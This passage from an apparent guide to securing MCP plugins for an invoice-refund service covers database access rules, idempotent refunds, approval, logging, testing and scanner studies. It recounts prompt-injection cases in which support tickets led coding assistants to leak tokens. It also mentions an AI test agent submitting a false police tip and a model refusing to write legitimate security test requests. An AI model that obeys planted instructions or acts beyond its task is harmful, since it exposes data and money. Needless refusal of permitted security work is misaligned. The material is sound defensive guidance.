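CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

At the start of each transaction, the program stores the customer number from the verified token:

```python
db.execute("SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', %s, true)",
           (str(user.customer_id),))
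```

A query for all invoices now returns only customer 17's. The last argument, `true`, makes the setting expire when the transaction ends. Without it, the next request on the same database connection could run as customer 17. If the program doesn't store a number, the query fails instead of returning everyone's data. As with the reporting tool described earlier, this protection works only if developers write the queries.

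PostgreSQL doesn't apply the row-level policy to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. It also doesn't apply the policy to the table's owner unless the `FORCE` line above is included. A view normally reads tables with the rights of the view's owner, so it can also expose rows that the policy would hide.

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated the risk of giving a plugin an account that can bypass a database's access rules. Its researchers built a customer support system on Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. Row-level rules kept the support staff's account from reading a table of access tokens, but a developer's coding assistant connected through Supabase's MCP server with a role that bypassed those rules.

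The researchers posed as a customer and submitted a support ticket that contained instructions for the assistant. When the developer asked to see the latest tickets, the assistant read the token table and copied the tokens into the ticket, where the researchers could read them. The policies were correct but never applied to this connection. An ordinary role would have stopped the assistant from reading the tokens, and a read-only role would have stopped it from writing them to the ticket.

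A narrower role isn't always enough. Willison (2025) describes an attack that Cato Networks' research team demonstrated against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee later used an AI action that processed it. The instructions ran with the employee's rights and could copy internal data into the outsider's ticket. Object-level checks would have allowed every request because the employee had permission to make it.

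David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its rights should drop to that party's rights, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. After an employee's assistant reads a supplier's delivery note, for example, the host would keep only the supplier's rights, which don't include refunds. The service can't apply this rule by itself because it doesn't receive the conversation. The host would have to switch to a token with fewer scopes once the note enters the context, and the service would then enforce those scopes.

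### Asana's data exposure

The Supabase and Atlassian cases were demonstrations, but Asana, which makes project management software, had a real exposure in 2025. Asana released its MCP server on 1 May and on 4 June found a bug that could let users at one customer read another customer's data. In a notice partly reproduced by the security company UpGuard, Asana wrote that it took the server down to investigate as soon as it discovered the flaw. It notified customers on 16 June.

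The bug may have affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. The exposed data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, but only those that the MCP server's user could access. Lyons reported in The Register that there was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data.

Asana's public incident report doesn't explain the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which defence would have prevented it. If the MCP server requested data under the wrong identity, a check in the service behind it might not have helped, because the request would have looked legitimate. If it asked for the wrong customer's records under the right identity, an object-level check would have refused the request. If it returned a stored result to the wrong person, the service would have received no second request to check. Plugins that cache results therefore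 have to store them separately for each user, as they do with tokens.

### Retries and double refunds

Suppose customer 17 asks for €50 back on the €80 invoice. The broker pays, but its reply gets lost and the handler's request times out. If the handler sends the request again, the customer may receive the money twice.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. When the broker receives a key it has already processed, it returns the first result without making another payment. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency itself, and that implementers may get it wrong or overlook it. Four requests on invoice 1042 would go like this:

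| Request | Key | Broker's response | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50, reply lost | A | Pays | €50 |
| €50, retry | A | Returns the first result | €50 |
| €50, new request | B | Refuses, because the total would be €100 | €50 |
| €30, new request | C | Pays | €80 |

The check that refuses key B can still fail when two requests arrive together, which happens easily because many models can call several tools at once. Starting again with nothing refunded, suppose the broker reads the balance first and pays afterwards:

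| Moment | First €50 request | Second €50 request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that €0 has been refunded | |
| 2 | | Reads that €0 has been refunded |
| 3 | Finds that €50 is within €80 and pays | |
| 4 | | Finds that €50 is within €80 and pays |

Both checks are correct when they run, yet the shop pays €100 on an €80 invoice. The broker has to make the check and the claim on the money one atomic step, meaning that no other request can act between them:

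```python
with db.transaction():
    is_new = db.execute(
        "INSERT INTO refunds (customer_id, request_key, invoice_id, "
        "amount_cents, status) VALUES (%s, %s, %s, %s, 'pending') "
        "ON CONFLICT (customer_id, request_key) DO NOTHING",
        (user.customer_id, key, invoice_id, amount_cents),
    ).rowcount
    if is_new:
        reserved = db.execute(
            "UPDATE invoices SET refunded_cents = refunded_cents + %s "
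            "WHERE invoice_id = %s AND customer_id = %s "
            "AND refunded_cents + %s <= total_cents",
            (amount_cents, invoice_id, user.customer_id, amount_cents),
        ).rowcount
        if not reserved:
            raise RefundRefused()  # also undoes the INSERT

return settle(user, key, invoice_id, amount_cents)
```

The `UPDATE` tests the balance and reserves the €50 in a single statement. The database locks the invoice's row during the update, so the second request waits and then fails the test because the total would be €100. A unique constraint on the customer and key lets the `INSERT` detect retries. It also prevents one customer from using another customer's key to get their result.

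The payment happens at an outside provider, so the broker can't include it in the database transaction, which records a reservation instead. The `settle` function loads the stored refund and first compares its invoice and amount with those in the new request, because a reused key with a different amount is an error. If the refund is still pending, `settle` sends it to the provider with a fixed idempotency key for that refund, so repeating the request to the provider is also safe. If the provider definitely rejects the refund, the broker releases the €50. After a timeout, the broker keeps the reservation until it knows the outcome.

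This code also shows why the broker has to validate amounts again. A refund of −5,000 cents passes the balance test and lowers `refunded_cents`, which leaves the customer with more to claim than before. The plugin's schema rejects negative numbers, but a script that calls the broker directly never goes through that schema. A rule in the database covers every caller:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ADD CHECK (amount_cents > 0);
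```

A handler that retries a refund by itself can reuse its idempotency key. But if the handler gives up and reports an unknown outcome, the model may retry with a new tool call. If the handler creates a fresh key for every call, that retry would become a new refund. The balance check would catch a second €50 refund, but it would miss a second €30 refund because the two together fit within €80. Building the key from the invoice number and amount would stop the duplicate, but it would also block a legitimate second refund of €30. It is better for the broker to issue the key before any money moves, in a separate step that can also be used for approval.

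### Limits on rate and spending

The broker described earlier refuses any single refund above €2,000, but an attacker could still issue 50 refunds of €1,999, almost €100,000 in total. The broker therefore needs a limit on the total as well. For example, each support employee could refund up to €500 a day, with anything above that needing a colleague's approval. The broker has to update this total in the same transaction as the refund, or simultaneous requests could exceed the limit, just as they exceeded the invoice's balance.

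Limits should apply per user rather than per access token, because the plugin can get a new token every few minutes. The plugin as a whole needs a limit too, in case an attacker takes over its process. Somebody could deliberately use up a hard overall limit and stop everyone's refunds, so when the plugin reaches its limit, the broker can hold further requests for an employee to review instead of rejecting them.

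Services need to limit reads as well. A customer rarely looks at more than a few invoices in an hour, so a request for a two-hundredth is probably an error or an attempt to copy data. Counting calls isn't always enough, because one search across ten years of invoices can use more computing power than a thousand simple lookups. The NSA warns that attackers can exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, and that operators may struggle to tell these from ordinary heavy use. Limits on running time and result size work even when operators can't tell the two apart.

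### Approving irreversible actions

The shop can't easily recover a refund once the customer has the money. For actions like this, a person should approve the exact request before the service carries it out. An argument such as `approved: true` doesn't prove that a person approved the request, because the model writes the argument. In Caldeira's bank example, the agent filled in the approval code by copying it from the prompt.

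The broker can enforce approval in four steps:

1. The plugin asks the broker to prepare a refund. The broker runs all its checks, stores the invoice, amount and recipient, and returns a key.
2. The shop's own website or app shows the customer a summary that the broker has written from its records: "Refund €50 of invoice 1042 to the card you paid with."
3. The customer approves the refund there, outside the chat.
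4. The broker runs its checks again and makes the payment, using the same key.

The model can pass the key along, but it can't approve the refund or change the amount afterwards. Each approval is tied to one key, so a retry can't pay the refund twice. An agent that controls the customer's browser may be able to click the approval button itself, so large refunds should require confirmation on a separate device.

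The host application can also hold a call until the user confirms it. This helps with services the shop doesn't control, and it gives users one familiar place to approve actions from many plugins. But the host's prompt covers only calls that go through that host. The NSA notes, quoting MCP's documentation, that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. It adds that some implementations have no way to record approvals. For its own refunds, the shop should enforce approval in the broker.

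Approval depends on people reading the request. A support employee who has confirmed sixty correct refunds today will probably confirm the next one out of habit. Even an employee who reads the request may not spot a bad one, since a €45 refund on an unfamiliar invoice looks like any other. When a background agent runs overnight, nobody is available to approve its requests.

The shop can reduce habitual clicking by asking for confirmation less often. Small refunds could go through without a prompt as long as the employee's daily total stays low. The daily limit also keeps an attacker from avoiding the prompt by splitting a large refund into small ones. The prompt should highlight anything unusual, such as a second refund on the same invoice. Sometimes the shop can make an action reversible instead. If the broker holds refunds for an hour before sending them to the provider, a customer who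 gets an email about an unexpected refund has time to cancel it.

### Recording the user, the plugin and the call together

After a disputed refund, the shop has to find out who asked for it and which program sent the request. If the login system records the user, the plugin records the call and the payment provider records the money, somebody has to match three logs by their timestamps. The broker can write one entry with all of it:

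```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:07Z",
  "user": "customer-17",
  "plugin": "invoice-plugin",
  "action": "refund",
  "invoice_id": 1042,
  "amount_cents": 5000,
  "request_key": "A",
  "approved_by": "customer-17",
  "outcome": "paid",
  "provider_reference": "re_20931"
}
```

The service should identify the user and plugin from the verified token, not from fields in the request. The host and plugin should log the same request key so that an investigator can trace a refund back to the conversation. The log should be stored where the plugin can't change it, because an attacker who takes over the plugin could otherwise remove the evidence.

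The log should also include refused requests. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so failed calls may reveal an attack early. The NSA recommends detecting repeated or malformed requests and authorization failures, and sending the records to the organisation's existing security monitoring. A sudden run of requests under one customer number for 30 other people's invoices is a strong warning sign, even though the broker refuses them all.

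Logs help only if someone looks at them. The Philadelphia police website had a record of the false tip from 18 July, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic didn't find the incident until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". In the Asana case, customers needed to know which of their employees had used the MCP server, and UpGuard reports that Asana offered them a list on request.

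### Duplicate work and services that nobody can change

Each business rule should be kept only in the service, because every caller passes through it. Writing the rule in the plugin as well duplicates work, and the two copies tend to become inconsistent. For example, the shop may shorten its refund period from 30 days to 14 in the plugin and forget to update the broker. If the rules are kept in the broker, the handler can drop its own balance check and turn the broker's refusal into a message that helps the model. The handler still needs to check the form of its arguments and use its sinks safely, because the broker can't do either for it.

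An old service that nobody can change is harder to protect. Suppose the shop's accounting system has one password that allows every operation, and the company that made the system has closed. The shop can put a gateway in front of it, a small program that holds the password and offers only the few operations that plugins need. The payment broker is such a gateway. It checks the token, the owner, the amount and the limits, writes the log entry, and only then calls the old system.

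The network must block every other route from the plugins to the accounting system, or an attacker could go around the gateway. Any other program that issues refunds should use the gateway too. If an accountant's desktop program changes balances directly, the gateway's figures become wrong and its atomic check no longer protects the invoice.

Ready-made products can do part of this work. The NSA lists reverse proxies and middleware firewalls among the standard tools for implementing its advice. These can check tokens and count requests, but a general proxy has no record that invoice 1042 belongs to customer 17. The agency also says that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and advises caution with sensitive data. The shop will probably have to write the ownership and balance checks itself. These take a few dozen lines for one operation, as the refund code shows.

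Some services need fewer of these protections. For a plugin that looks up public weather data, a rate limit can be enough. The shop should start by protecting the operations that move money, reveal personal data or delete something.

### Permitted actions that the user did not want

Suppose customer 17 asks, "How much would I get back if I returned one of the two chairs?" The model wrongly treats the question as a refund request and requests a €50 refund. The token is valid, the invoice belongs to the customer, the amount is within the balance and no limit applies. Every permission check passes because the customer is entitled to this refund, even though they hadn't asked for it.

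The police tip was an error of the same kind. The form was open to the public, and neither the website's rules nor the test's instructions prohibited a model from filling it in. The spam filter stopped the tip because of its content or appearance, not because the sender lacked permission. According to the police account in The Straits Times, Anthropic shut down the test after finding the incident and added a validation step for future tests.

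The shop can make misunderstandings like the one about the chairs less likely by offering a separate tool that calculates a refund without making it. The model can then answer a question about the amount without calling `refund_invoice`. Approval can catch many of the remaining errors, since a customer who had only asked a question would probably notice a request to confirm a refund. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the leftover risk. That advice applies to actions that the shop can't delay or reverse and that users can't reliably judge from an approval prompt.

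## Testing, repairing and measuring the security of plugin code

Before each release, the shop can test the invoice plugin in six ways. Each finds flaws that the others miss:

| Test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to handlers, without a model | Broken checks of amounts, formats and error messages | Inputs the developer didn't think of |
| Generated hostile inputs | Crashes, and odd values that get past a check | Violations of rules that nobody wrote down |
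| Static tracing from arguments to sinks | Unsafe paths to a shell, query, file or network request, even in code that no test runs | Missing permission checks and unfamiliar sinks |
| Secret scanning | Keys in code, old commits and released packages | Keys in unfamiliar formats |
| Requests for another customer's invoice | Missing ownership checks | Any operation without such a test |
| Tests through a live model | Confusing tool descriptions and prompt injections that work | Handler flaws that the model happens to hide |

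Only the last test needs a live model, and it can run overnight and before a release. The others use little enough compute to run after every code change.

### Tests without a model

A model mostly sends sensible arguments, so a developer who tests only by chatting rarely reaches the values that break a handler. Test code can send anything. The shop runs the plugin, the payment broker and a database of invented customers, and replaces the payment provider with a fake one that only records payments. In this test, customer 17 requests a refund on invoice 1043, which belongs to customer 18:

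```python
def test_refund_for_another_customer(customer_17, provider):
    other = customer_17.call(
        "refund_invoice", invoice_id=1043, amount_cents=100)
    missing = customer_17.call(
        "refund_invoice", invoice_id=999999, amount_cents=100)

    assert other.is_error
    assert other.text == missing.text
    assert provider.payments == []
```

`customer_17` is a test client that sends calls with customer 17's token. The second assertion checks that the plugin gives the same reply for another customer's invoice as for one that doesn't exist. The third catches a handler that returns an error after it has paid.

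A test like this can pass for the wrong reason, such as an expired test token that makes every call fail. A second test should therefore confirm that customer 18 can refund the same invoice. The shop needs to run both tests on every tool that takes an invoice number, and repeat them with requests sent straight to the broker.

Simultaneous refunds need their own test, which sends two €50 requests for the €80 invoice at the same moment and checks that the provider paid only once. The test should repeat this many times, because a flawed broker fails only when the requests overlap in certain ways.

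Developers can't think of every bad value, but a library such as Hypothesis for Python can generate hundreds and check that a rule holds for all of them. For the accountants' version of `export_invoice`, which allows subfolders, the rule is that no file may appear outside the invoice folder:

```python
PIECES = ["..", ".", "/", "-", " ", "may", "1042", ".pdf"]

@given(st.lists(st.sampled_from(PIECES), max_size=8).map("".join))
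def test_exports_stay_in_folder(filename):
    before = files_outside(ROOT)
    try:
        export_invoice(1042, filename, user=ACCOUNTANT)
    except ToolError:
        pass
    assert files_outside(ROOT) == before
```

The helper `files_outside` lists the other files in a throwaway container. The generator builds names from suspicious pieces because purely random text would rarely put two dots next to a slash.

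With the path check and exclusive file creation shown earlier, this test soon fails on an empty name. An empty name makes the path the invoice folder itself, which passes the path check, but trying to create a file there raises an error that the handler doesn't catch. The handler writes nothing outside the folder, but it needs another check for this case.

The same approach works for whole messages. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers on the public internet with Corvus, an open-source tool that sends MCP messages with wrong version numbers, missing identifiers or unknown method names. Of 414 servers, 52 mishandled such messages. A plugin should answer malformed messages with a standard error code, never a stack trace or an internal path.

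### Static tracing and secret scanning

A static analyser reads code without running it, so it also covers branches that no test reaches. GitHub's CodeQL can trace a value from a handler's parameter to a sink if it recognises both. An MCP handler doesn't look like the web request handlers that many standard queries are written for, so a scan with default settings may report nothing. Sun and colleagues wrote 1,232 lines of custom queries for MCP servers. Their list of sinks has 274 functions for Python and 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript.

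The shop should first try its analyser on a copy of the plugin with a deliberate flaw, such as the unsafe call to `make-pdf`. If the analyser misses the flaw, a clean report on the real code is little evidence that the code is secure.

Even a well-configured analyser won't report a missing ownership check, because it treats a bound parameter as safe even when the value is the number of someone else's invoice.

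A secret scan should cover the project's whole Git history and the finished package or container image, because a build can copy in a settings file that was never in the repository. The shop can also use marked mock credentials, as in the skills study, by running all its tests with a fake payment key and then searching every result, log and error message for that key.

### Tests through a live model

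For the last kind of test, the shop connects the plugin to the real host and model. Some tasks are ordinary, such as asking how much the refund for a chair would be, which shouldn't trigger a refund. Others include a delivery note with planted instructions. The test should record the calls that reach the plugin, because the model's account of its calls may be wrong. The shop needs to run each task several times, since the same request can lead to different calls, and repeat the whole set when the model or a tool description changes.

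These tests measure the model, the host and the plugin together, so the handler may still be vulnerable even if an attack fails. When Sun and colleagues tested the path flaw in lanhu-mcp, the value didn't look like a project number, so the model replaced it with one that did. The flaw was still in the code, and a caller without a model could have exploited it directly.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

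VIPER-MCP, the scanner that found the bytebot flaw, combines static tracing with a live model. Sun and colleagues published it in May 2026. It works in two phases, the first of which only reads the code:

1. CodeQL traces handler parameters to shell commands, network requests and file operations, and reports each path that has no suitable sanitiser.
2. A second set of queries finds the function that contains the path and links it to a specific tool. An ordinary report names only a file and a line, which doesn't tell a tester which tool to call.

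The second phase runs the server in isolation and tries to reach the sink:

3. A model writes four differently worded requests that should lead an agent to call the suspect tool with a test value.
4. The agent carries out the requests. Small hooks on the dangerous functions record what actually arrives there.
5. Another model scores each attempt on whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the test value got.
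6. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the scanner rewrites the request but keeps its goal. If the tool was right but the value didn't get through, the scanner keeps the request and changes only the value. It then tries again, starting from the best attempts so far.

In the large scan, the scanner counts a flaw as confirmed only if the test has a visible effect. The command injection in context-sync took eight rounds.

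Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers when they wrote the paper. They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had checked and found clean:

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 clean servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
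|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without using the server's code to guide its tests, so it often fails to reach the vulnerable handler. Cisco's scanner evaluates tools mainly by their descriptions, which rarely reveal coding flaws. Both also flagged tools that were powerful but safe.

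The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because the tool itself had found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of flaw it doesn't cover, such as SQL injection. All ten must be among the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found, so it missed about 16% of those, which is still a good result for an automated tool.

The scanner missed 10 vulnerable servers when it used feedback scores to choose its next attempt, and 53 when it chose at random. Without the link from a suspect path to a tool, it missed 45.

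The choice of model matters as much. The scanner triggered flaws in up to 88 of the 130 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the test requests, but in at most 2 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, because Claude refused to write the requests. A developer who builds a similar test should therefore first check that it can find a known flaw.

A full run of VIPER-MCP took 15 minutes per server on average, which is short enough for a nightly test. It doesn't look for missing permission checks or broken logins, so the test with customer 18's invoice is still needed.

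### How developers repair flaws

In a July 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues examined 53 disclosed flaws in 45 MCP servers. Untrusted input reached a sink in 43 of the flaws (81%), including 27 command injection flaws (51% of all flaws) and 9 path traversal flaws. Six of the other ten flaws allowed unauthorized access.

Developers had repaired 41 of the 53 flaws. The average repair changed 204 lines in five or six functions, which is surprising because such flaws often consist of one unsafe call. A few large commits can raise the average, and a commit may include tests or unrelated changes. But repairs can also be large because a developer who replaces a shell command in one tool often has to do the same in several others.

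Repairs took 37 days on average, counted from the first public report. Flaws that developers fixed before anyone published them would shorten this average, and it excludes time spent on private reports. The twelve unrepaired flaws had been public for 92 days on average when data collection ended. Developers had responded to reports of nine of them without fixing the flaw, and hadn't responded to the other three.

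Four of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. A repair often fails because the developer blocks the reported example but leaves open other ways to reach the same sink. The Markdownify patch, for instance, would have failed a test that used a redirect to an internal address.

The shop can reduce this risk with a fixed routine:

1. Write a test that reproduces the flaw and fails.
2. Repair the code at the sink, so that the protection covers every caller.
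3. Search the other tools for the same pattern.
4. Generate variations of the reported input and run them against the repaired code.
5. Keep the tests, publish the affected versions and tell users which version to install.

For the second step, Sun and colleagues prefer repairs that remove the dangerous interpretation altogether, such as replacing a shell command with an argument list.

People who find a flaw also need a way to report it to somebody who can repair it. Kumar and colleagues found that some repositories lacked a `SECURITY.md` file, the usual place on GitHub for instructions on reporting vulnerabilities. Padilla also ran into this problem and sometimes had to report flaws on public issue pages. A short file with a working contact address takes a few minutes to write.

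### An audit of public servers

Source code doesn't show how an operator has configured a server, so Padilla tested running servers. In four searches in July 2026, he found 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers. By the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give the developers time to fix them.

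The server lectorium-corpus-mcp inserted search terms directly into a database query. Padilla confirmed the SQL injection from the size of the reply, without reading the documents it returned. The server epwforge had a tool that fetched any web address. A request for Amazon's metadata address took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla regards the delay as proof that the server could reach the address, but a connection that timed out would look similar. Restricting the tool to an allowlist of domains was the right repair in either case.

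The audit's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. The paper calls these servers "unauthenticated" in places, but some used static tokens or API keys instead. In the third search, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

The way Padilla selected servers also inflates the 91.8%. The study tested only servers that anyone could reach without logging in, and excluded those that answered the first request with an authentication error, as a properly configured OAuth server does. Zhou and colleagues' larger survey, which included servers with a login, found OAuth on 30%, a much better estimate for remote servers in general.

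Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a credential. He identified them from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent at most harmless test commands, so the number that would run any command is uncertain. Even a fraction of them would be a serious problem, because anyone who found one could control its server.

Of the 464 servers in the third search, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary test versions. These disappearances make repairs hard to verify, because a server that disappears after a report may return at another address with the same flaw.

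### What each sample can support

Two other studies of the field produced very different numbers. He et al. searched the CVE database for "MCP" and found 119 records, most of which used the abbreviation for something else, such as chip packaging. After filtering, they kept 24 flaws. Kumar et al. ran static analysers on 222 popular Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%).

| Study | Sample | Main result | What it can support |
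|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 53 disclosed flaws in servers | 81% involved untrusted input reaching a sink | Which flaws people report, and how developers respond |
| He and colleagues | 24 disclosed flaws in servers, clients and development kits | 75% involved weak input validation | The same, for more kinds of software |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with over 100 GitHub stars | 86% had at least one alert | Where a reviewer should look first |
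| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | 106 confirmed flaws | A minimum number of exploitable flaws |
| Padilla | 414 open servers on the internet | 68 reportable flaws | What strangers can reach on servers without a login |

The two studies of disclosed flaws agree that poor input handling is the main cause, but they aren't independent. Both searched public vulnerability records up to February 2026, so they partly describe the same flaws. Their totals also depend heavily on filtering. Shi and colleagues kept 35 server flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, while He and colleagues kept 11 from a very similar search.

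Neither study can show how common flaws are in plugins. A flaw enters these databases only if somebody looks for it, finds it and reports it. Command injection lends itself to reporting because a researcher can prove it with a single request. A missing ownership check is harder to prove from outside because the researcher has to work out who should have had access.

Kumar and colleagues' analysers raised 15,962 alerts. The most common kind, at 30%, was missing authorization, and command injection wasn't among the top five. The alerts aren't confirmed flaws, however. A plugin that runs on one person's laptop may need no authorization of its own, and an analyser can't determine whether it does. A model drafted the 54 custom queries for one of the tools, and the researchers checked that they ran reliably, but the paper doesn't report how often the alerts were right.

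At the other extreme, VIPER-MCP found 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories, or about one per 376. This is a lower bound, because VIPER-MCP covers only three kinds of flaw and two language families, and it can confirm a flaw only in a server it can start. Many servers depend on outside services that an automated scan can't provide. The true share of vulnerable plugins must lie between this figure and Kumar and colleagues' 86%, and the studies don't narrow that range much.

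Padilla's sample leaves out plugins that run locally, which may be the majority. One person did all the manual checks, and the automated counts behind them are estimates. For example, Corvus flagged possible command injection on 38 servers, which is more than half the total number of vulnerabilities Padilla reported.

These figures are useful for planning tests, though none of them gives the probability that the invoice plugin has a flaw. Shell commands and file paths deserve the first review because attackers and researchers already look there. Ownership checks deserve as much attention because the shop can't expect a scanner or an outsider to notice when one is missing.

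### Security instructions in tool descriptions

The security guidance for tool descriptions mentioned earlier comes from SpellSmith, a system by Shi and colleagues. It uses a tool's description and parameters to estimate which flaws the tool might have. Its warnings identify which arguments may be hostile and which requests the model should refuse. The model checks its plan against these warnings before each call.

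The researchers tested the warnings and the self-check separately on GPT-4o, using malicious prompts based on real flaws. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Guidance in the tool description | Without the self-check | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

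The full system reduced successful attacks from more than half of all attempts to almost none. The 0.13% given earlier is higher because it counts every prompt that succeeded at least once. Most of the improvement came from the self-check. A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw, and better than a general warning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from specific wording that leads the model to produce more cautious output, even if the warning is inaccurate.

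A plugin's author writes the tool descriptions but can't get the full benefit alone, because the self-check needs an extra step in the host. Without that step, 6.69% of attack attempts still succeeded, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

The experiment measured only attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate calls the added caution would block. It also used a fixed set of prompts on one older model. VIPER-MCP got past models' caution by revising its requests after each failure, and a determined attacker could do the same.

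The warnings also can't stop requests sent directly to a server, which is how Padilla ran his tests. He and his colleagues note that attackers can exploit server flaws without involving a model. A bound parameter or an argument list works for every caller, whichever model the host uses.

An operator could still use SpellSmith as a stopgap while waiting for a repair, which takes 37 days on average. The shop's developers can change the code of their own plugin, so repairing it comes first.

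### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input, while tests try only some inputs. The proof is a mathematical argument that a computer can check. Until recently, experts needed years to write such proofs, so few projects had them.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The model can try again, and people need to trust only the checker.

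In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that people had missed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with generated inputs, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

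EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a precise but narrow guarantee. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass input to a library. For any input under 64 MB, these programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The result applies to a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

Proofs like these can help a plugin written in Python, because Python plugins often use C libraries to read PDFs and images. A memory error in such a library could let an attacker take over the import process through a supplier's document. But the shop's server probably has a different kind of processor, so it runs a different compiled version of the library, which the proof doesn't cover. The plugin may also call functions that none of the 239 test programs use.

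Memory safety doesn't include permission checks either. A refund handler that pays customer 17 for customer 18's invoice neither crashes nor corrupts memory. To rule this out, somebody would have to state the required properties formally, for example that every refund belongs to the customer in the token and that refunds never exceed the invoice's total. A model could then write a proof covering every order in which simultaneous requests can arrive, including those a test would reach only by luck. People would still have to check that the properties are the ones the shop wants and that the proof describes the database's behaviour correctly.

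For now, a few dozen lines of refund code are a good candidate for such a proof, because the rules are short and a mistake costs money. Ordinary tests give more protection for the same effort in the rest of the plugin.

### The repair backlog

AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public record of those flaws.

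VulnCheck, a security company, criticizes that record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, only 217 of the 37,966 findings it counts were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes. Poireault (2026) brought the count to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

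Dividing 217 by 37,966 exaggerates the problem, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody outside had reviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) separates the stages:

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model generated | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside experts reviewed | 6,376 |
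| Reviewed candidates that the experts confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to developers | 5,087 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

On this basis, developers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. By 30 November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of that increase may come from checking older reports, not from new repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public record covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without appearing in it.

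Even the better figure leaves more than 4,000 reported flaws without a confirmed repair, partly because each report creates work. By VulnCheck's count, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The outside experts had confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. Both figures can be right, because a reviewer may confirm a real bug that the developers don't consider a security risk, and curl is only one project.

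Plugin developers will receive more of these reports, and many maintain their code alone. A report is much easier to handle if it comes with a test that reproduces the flaw and a proposed repair that passes the test. The models that find flaws can write both. The developer should still run the other tests and read the change, because a model can write a repair that blocks only the reported example as easily as a person can.

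Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. The average MCP repair in Shi and colleagues' survey took a week longer. A team that wants to meet such a deadline needs its tests, security contact and release procedure in place before the first report arrives.
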